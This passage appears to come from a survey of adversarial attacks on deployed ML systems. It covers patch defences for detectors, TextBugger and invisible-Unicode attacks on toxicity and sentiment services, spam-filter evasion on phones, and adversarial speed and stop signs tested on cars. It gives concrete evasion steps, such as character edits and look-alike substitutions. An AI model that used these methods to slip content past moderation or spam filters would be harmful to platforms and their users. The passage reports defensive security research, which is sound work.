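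These attacks substantially weakened many of the defences. SAC was easy to bypass, and so was LGS once the patch was smooth. NutNet led the main table but was more vulnerable than DIFFender, which is slower and had a mean of only 56.23%. PAD was largely unaffected. Zmask and Jedi also held up relatively well, because a patch that avoids the features they look for tends to be a weaker attack. Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the detector, and Jedi looks for unusually complex image regions.

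PAD's result needs the most caution. PAD relies on a large segmentation model, and the researchers could not pass gradients through the defence. They instead made the patch resemble its surroundings, a much less direct attack. DIFFender's random steps also make gradients unreliable, though an attacker could average over many runs. In both cases, as with SAFER's votes, the attack may have failed because it was poorly suited to the defence. Certified defences avoid this uncertainty within their stated limits, but they scored well below NutNet in a test with a single T-SEA patch.

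### Training the detector instead of filtering the image

A filter gives an adaptive attacker a separate component to fool. Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *PBCAT*, instead apply adversarial training to the detector itself. It is harder than for image classifiers because each picture may contain many objects, and searching for the worst patch position on every one would take too long. PBCAT prepares each training image like this:

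1. Place a square patch at a random point inside each object's box. A fixed position would let the detector work out the edges of the box from the patch.
2. Divide the patch into a grid of smaller squares and compute the gradient once.
3. Keep the half of the squares with the largest average gradient, where changes affect the loss most, and let their pixels change freely.
4. Add a faint perturbation of at most 4 brightness levels to the whole image.
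5. Train the detector to find the correct boxes anyway.

PBCAT includes a faint perturbation because training on patches alone doesn't prepare a detector for adversarial clothing, which covers most of the body. Doubling the size of the training patches made the detector less robust, perhaps because the larger patches hid too much of each object. PBCAT uses the same backward pass to update the perturbations and the detector's weights, so training takes about as long as usual.

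A Faster R-CNN trained with PBCAT reached an average precision for people of 60.2% under AdvTexture, 29.7 points above the best earlier defence, and 56.4% under AdvCaT, which disguises its pattern as ordinary camouflage. These scores aren't directly comparable with NutNet's 76.53% in APDE, because they come from an adaptive test with clothing patterns, while NutNet's comes mostly from small patches designed without taking the defence into account.

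## Tests on commercial text services and cars

Researchers can download most benchmark models, but they can't see inside a commercial product. The product may use an unknown model, clean up its inputs or combine several outputs before acting. Any of these can defeat an attack that works in the laboratory, so researchers have also attacked commercial products.

### TextBugger on sentiment and toxicity services

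Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *TextBugger*, attacked services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and several smaller companies. Some of the services rate the sentiment of a text, and others detect toxic content such as insults and threats. The services returned confidence scores, so TextBugger could run as a score-based attack:

1. Split the text into sentences and submit each one alone. Start with the sentence that gets the text's label with the highest confidence.
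2. Delete each word of that sentence in turn to find the words that matter most.
3. Try five edits on the most important word. For "foolish", they are a space inside the word ("f oolish"), a missing letter ("folish"), two swapped letters ("fooilsh"), a character that looks similar or sits next to it on the keyboard ("fo0lish"), and a related word ("silly").
4. Keep the edit that lowers the score most, and move on to the next word until the label changes. Give up if the text's similarity to the original falls to 0.8.

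TextBugger saves queries by ranking sentences before words. In a review with ten sentences of 20 words each, testing every word by deletion takes 200 queries. TextBugger uses ten queries to rank the sentences and 20 to rank the words in the top sentence, where a few edits may be enough to change the classification.

The table shows results on IMDB film reviews for the four sentiment services and on Wikipedia comments for Perspective, Google's toxicity-detection service. For the last column, a Microsoft spellchecker corrected the altered texts before each service classified them.

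| Service | Accuracy before | ASR | Words changed | ASR after spellcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Google Cloud | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| Google Perspective | 98.7% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |

Two or three edits changed the label that Amazon's service gave to an IMDB review of average length. In one negative review, the edits were "wea k", "Unf0rtunately" and "terrib1e".

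Readers had little trouble with such changes. Li and colleagues showed 500 original and 500 altered texts to 297 crowd workers, who gave the expected label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. The workers also marked errors, but found only 30.1% of the edits. This is better than most word-substitution attacks did with readers, probably because people can still read a misspelled word. The workers judged only sentiment and toxicity, so the study can't show whether finer details survived.

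The spellchecker stopped most of the attacks, but TextBugger generated its attack texts without a spellchecker in place. An attacker who knew about the spellchecker could replace more words with related ones, since it corrected fewer than 10% of those substitutions.

Li and colleagues also altered texts to attack their own models, then submitted them to the services. On IMDB, these transfer attacks had success rates of 15% to 31%. Some of these successes may not be due to the attack, since Amazon's service misclassified 24.7% of the unaltered reviews and the attacks' success rate against it was only 19% to 25%. The evidence is clearer for Perspective, which misclassified 1.3% of unaltered comments and 23% to 38% of the transferred texts.

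The companies replied that they would fix the problems in their next versions, so the success rates apply only to versions from 2019 or earlier.

### Characters that readers can't see

An attacker can change a text imperceptibly because strings that differ to a computer can look identical on a screen. Computers store each character as a number, assigned by a standard called Unicode. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а", for example, have different numbers but the same shape.

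Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used this to attack text models with four kinds of change:

- **Invisible characters** take up no space on the screen but can split a word into pieces that the model doesn't recognize.
- **Look-alikes** replace a letter with a similar one from another alphabet.
- **Reorderings** use the control characters for mixing English with Arabic or Hebrew, so the letters appear in a different order from the one in which the computer stores them.
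- **Deletions** add a letter followed by a backspace. The screen shows neither, but the model may read both.

A genetic search chose the positions of up to five such changes. In one example, a toxicity score for "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2%, although the sentence looked the same. Look-alike characters, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of a toxicity classifier published by IBM by up to 75%. Boucher and colleagues also tested Google's Perspective on 50 toxic sentences and found it vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change.

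Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier, or on two other models that label names and emotions, probably because their tokenizers discarded the characters before they reached the model. Small differences in preprocessing can therefore determine whether an attack works, even when two services use similar networks.

The attack works almost as well without confidence scores. Boucher and colleagues tried to force a chosen answer from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They succeeded in up to 80.0% of cases with access to the model's confidence scores and 79.6% with access to the label alone. Both figures overstate the attack's success, because it aimed at each of the three possible answers in turn, including the correct one, which the model would usually have given anyway.

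These changes are easier to undo than a faint perturbation of an image. Any pixel value is valid, so a defender can't tell which pixels an attacker altered, but a text service can usually remove invisible characters without losing meaning. Look-alikes are harder to undo, since the service needs a table that maps each one to the ordinary letter. Boucher and colleagues also tried turning the text into an image and reading it back with character-recognition software. In a test on machine translation, this stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions and most of those that used look-alikes, but lowered the quality of ordinary translations by 6.2%.

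Search engines had the same weakness. Before Boucher and colleagues reported the problem to Google, a search for "The meaning of life" with 250 invisible characters returned no results, while the ordinary phrase returned about 990 million. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used such characters to manipulate results on Google and Bing.

### Spam filters on phones in 2026

Such tricks still worked on consumer products in 2026. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three messaging apps that filter spam: Mezo on Android, and SMS Shield and VeroSMS on the iPhone. They sent messages from a new SIM card with no history, so the apps had to judge the text instead of the sender's reputation.

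They first checked which changes survive delivery. Invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact on both kinds of phone, but reorderings didn't, because the sending app corrupted the control character. The table shows the share of spam messages that each app caught:

| App | Unaltered | Space inside a word | Related word | Invisible characters | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 72.5% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
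| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 68.6% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

Look-alike characters cut detection roughly in half. Putting a visible space inside a word reduced it nearly as much, so a spammer who doesn't mind a few odd-looking words gains little from making the changes invisible.

Salman and colleagues also report that the apps caught only 32% to 37% of reordered messages. This is puzzling because, according to their own delivery check, no phone could have received those messages intact. The figures for the other changes don't have this problem.

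The test also leaves out the filters that phone companies run on their networks, which check the sender and the number of messages as well as the text. These filters might block a spammer who sends thousands of messages, even if the text would get past the app's filter.

Some spam services miss so much ordinary spam that an attacker hardly needs adversarial examples. Salman and colleagues tested three general-purpose services on unaltered text messages. One caught 14.6% of the spam and another caught 31.3%. The third caught 83.4% but also flagged 65% of legitimate messages.

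Training on a large collection of text messages helped with visible changes but not with look-alike characters. A BERT classifier that Salman and colleagues trained themselves caught 99.0% of unaltered spam, 94.1% of spam with spaces inside words, and only 41.3% of spam with look-alike characters. Adversarial training on typos protected well against other typos but much less against look-alike characters. Combining several models and flagging a message if any of them classified it as spam was more robust but produced more false alarms. Salman and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of the apps and services, but none had replied six months later.

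### Altered speed-limit signs in 2019

An attack on a car's camera requires a physical object for the car to drive past. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, made adversarial speed-limit signs and drove past them on a test track in Israel. They wanted an ordinary car's sign-recognition system to read a different limit from the one on the sign.

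The researchers had no access to the car's model, so they computed the adversarial signs using classifiers they had trained on German traffic signs. They used a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over simulated views of a sign. They limited the perturbation to shades of grey so that it would look like dirt or fading.

Morgulis and colleagues displayed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television because printing hundreds of them at full size would have been expensive. They photographed the signs from different distances and angles and ran the photographs through a classifier they hadn't used to make the signs. They kept about 100 that fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the usable views, then chose a smaller set by hand and printed those.

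The car passed the signs at 30 to 70 km/h over several laps, while Morgulis and colleagues read the system's output from its internal data network. The system either read the true limit, read the false limit, ignored the sign, or froze for about a minute. They counted a false reading or a freeze as a success. About 40% of the printed signs succeeded, and these worked on almost every lap.

The 40% rate applies to signs that had already passed a demanding selection. Before adding the television step, Morgulis and colleagues had expected fewer than 5% to transfer. The rate would be higher for an attacker who only wanted to hide a speed limit, because signs that the car ignored would also count as successes. The experiment is good evidence that a sign made without access to the car's model can repeatedly fool the car, but it tested only one car.

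### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in 2025. They rented or borrowed four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limits, including one that did both, so there were five functions to attack.

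The researchers chose three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because each had already transferred between models in physical tests. They computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two surrogates and five functions make 30 combinations. For each, they put the altered sign on the roof of a car park and drove past it three times at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

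Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two worked in all three runs, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models.

Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car, the one that also recognized speed limits. One used RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other used SIB computed on YOLOv5. The published transfer rates would have predicted this outcome poorly. RP2's rate was only 18.9%, while FTE, with a rate of 89.8%, failed on all four cars. FTE's designers had reported fooling a commercial car.

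Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because the code wasn't public. Their versions worked about as well as the originals or better on the models used to create them, so the failures probably weren't due to poor copying. The cars couldn't have got the right answer from a map either, because the signs were put on a car park roof only for the test.

Three runs are too few to measure an attack's reliability. An attack with a 70% success rate would succeed in all three runs about a third of the time, and one with a 30% success rate would fail in all three equally often. The finding that most combinations failed is much better supported than the 100% success rate of the other two.

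Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure appears too high to be a minimum. They tested one model from each of four brands but, to keep the cars anonymous, they name five possible models and count all sales of those five brands. Models from the same brand may also have different cameras and software.

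### A car that remembers signs

Part of the gap between 6.67% and 51.6% comes from how the studies measured success. The original papers counted the video frames in which a detector missed the sign, but a car that stores its detections needs to recognize a sign only once.

Wang and colleagues tested this by placing a sign in view of a parked car for one to three seconds. They then removed it, waited up to a minute, and drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization, because the car keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the location, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking discards an object within about three seconds after it disappears.

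Memory makes hiding a sign harder and inventing one easier. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to recognize a sign as it approaches, and an attack works on each with a probability of 90%. A hiding attack must work all ten times, which happens with a probability of

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35%.

An appearing attack needs to work only once. If it had a 90% chance of working on each of ten independent tries, it would fail on all ten with a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Even with a 20% chance per try, it would work at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

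Wang and colleagues turn this into two formulas. They divide the approach, of length d, into n equal stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each. Write hᵢ for this share in stretch i for a hiding attack and aᵢ for an appearing attack. If the car travels at speed v and needs a time t to memorize a sign, it has d/(vt) chances in all, or d/(nvt) per stretch. The success rates for the whole approach are then

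SysHA = Πᵢ hᵢ^(d/(nvt)) for hiding, and

SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − aᵢ)^(d/(nvt)) for appearing,

where Πᵢ means multiplying over all the stretches. With an approach of 30 m, a speed of 15 m/s and a memorization time of 0.2 seconds, the car has ten chances. If a hiding attack works in 90% of frames in every stretch, SysHA is again 35%.

To see how much this matters for real attacks, Wang and colleagues printed stop signs, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 m and ran the detectors on the video. They averaged SysHA over three speeds and a range of memorization times. The transfer columns give averages over six detectors that the attacker hadn't used:

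| Hiding attack | White-box: frames fooled | White-box: SysHA | Transfer: frames fooled | Transfer: SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

SysHA depends largely on the distance range where the attack is weakest. With full access to the model, RP2 hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 m but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 m, so a car that remembers earlier detections would almost always recognize the sign eventually. RP2 and FTE have a higher SysHA in the transfer test even though they fooled the detectors in fewer frames. This is probably because they worked at nearly every distance on one or two of the six detectors, which raised the average.

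SIB's appearing attack had a SysAA of 87.6% with full access and 64.2% in the transfer test, far above the SysHA of its hiding attack. But Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the cars' vulnerability to appearing attacks is still a prediction.

The formulas assume that the chances are independent, which is often false. The printed pattern, the light and the camera stay the same throughout the approach, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. In the extreme case, all ten chances succeed or fail together, and both kinds of attack succeed 90% of the time. SysHA therefore tends to underestimate the success of hiding attacks, and SysAA tends to overestimate that of appearing attacks. The car tests are consistent with this, since all 30 combinations gave the same result in all three runs. Even without independence, appearing attacks are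 at least as likely to succeed as hiding attacks with the same success rate per chance, because they need to work only once rather than every time.

The memorization time is also unknown, though the parked cars needed at most one second to memorize, the shortest time Wang and colleagues tried. In the example with 30 m and 90%, SysHA is 81% if memorizing takes one second and 1.5% if it takes a twentieth of a second.

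Speed matters when a car remembers signs, because a hiding attack must then work every time the car checks for one. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m before a sign. If it checked once per second and the attack had a 90% chance of working each time, the attack would hide the sign throughout the approach only 9% of the time. At 30 mph, the approach takes less than four seconds, and the same attack would succeed 68% of the time. The slow tests may therefore make cars with a memory look safer than they would be on a road.

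Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and both successful attacks fooled a car that had it. Differences between the cars' recognition models must also matter, but Wang and colleagues couldn't examine them.

### What an outsider can learn

When a text service returns confidence scores, an attacker can see after every query whether the last edit helped. TextBugger took an average of 4.6 seconds per IMDB review to fool Amazon's service. The spam apps show only whether they flagged a message, but an attacker can install one and send test messages to their own phone.

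An attacker learns much less from a car than from a text service. The cars that Wang and colleagues tested displayed a speed limit only when they were halfway past the sign. Each drive therefore shows only whether the attack worked, not how close a failed attack came or at what distance the car recognized the sign. Testing 14 signs three times each took more than two hours per car, or about three minutes per drive. At that pace, the 1,134 queries that TextFooler used on an average IMDB review would take more than two days without a break. Morgulis and colleagues read a car's data network, but they still saw only the system's final answer.

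Car attackers therefore have to do most of their work on surrogates and hope that the result transfers, as in both car studies. But they can buy or rent a car of the right model and test signs in private, whereas a text service may notice a stream of nearly identical queries.

### Attacks outside research

Criminals have used invisible characters against email filters. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), the security company Avanan discovered in late 2018 that phishing emails were getting past Microsoft Office 365's protections because attackers had put these characters inside malicious links. Boucher and colleagues describe a 2018 discussion among developers of the open-source spam filter SpamAssassin about invisible characters in sextortion scams, in which the sender threatens to publish intimate material.

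These cases don't show how often the trick worked, or that it fooled a neural network. A filter that compares links with a list of known malicious addresses would also miss a link with an extra character. Some older uses of look-alike characters targeted people. In July 2000, scammers registered an address that looked like paypal.com but had a capital "I" in place of the "l", and used it to collect passwords. The altered pictures that NIST reports from a commercial phishing detector are closer to adversarial examples in the modern sense, because that detector used an image classifier.

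All of these cases involve email or websites, where an attempt costs almost nothing and a criminal can profit even if most attempts fail. The evidence on cars comes from researchers who made the altered signs and tested them on a closed track and an empty car park roof. Their results show what some cars would misread, but not whether anyone has tried it on a public road.
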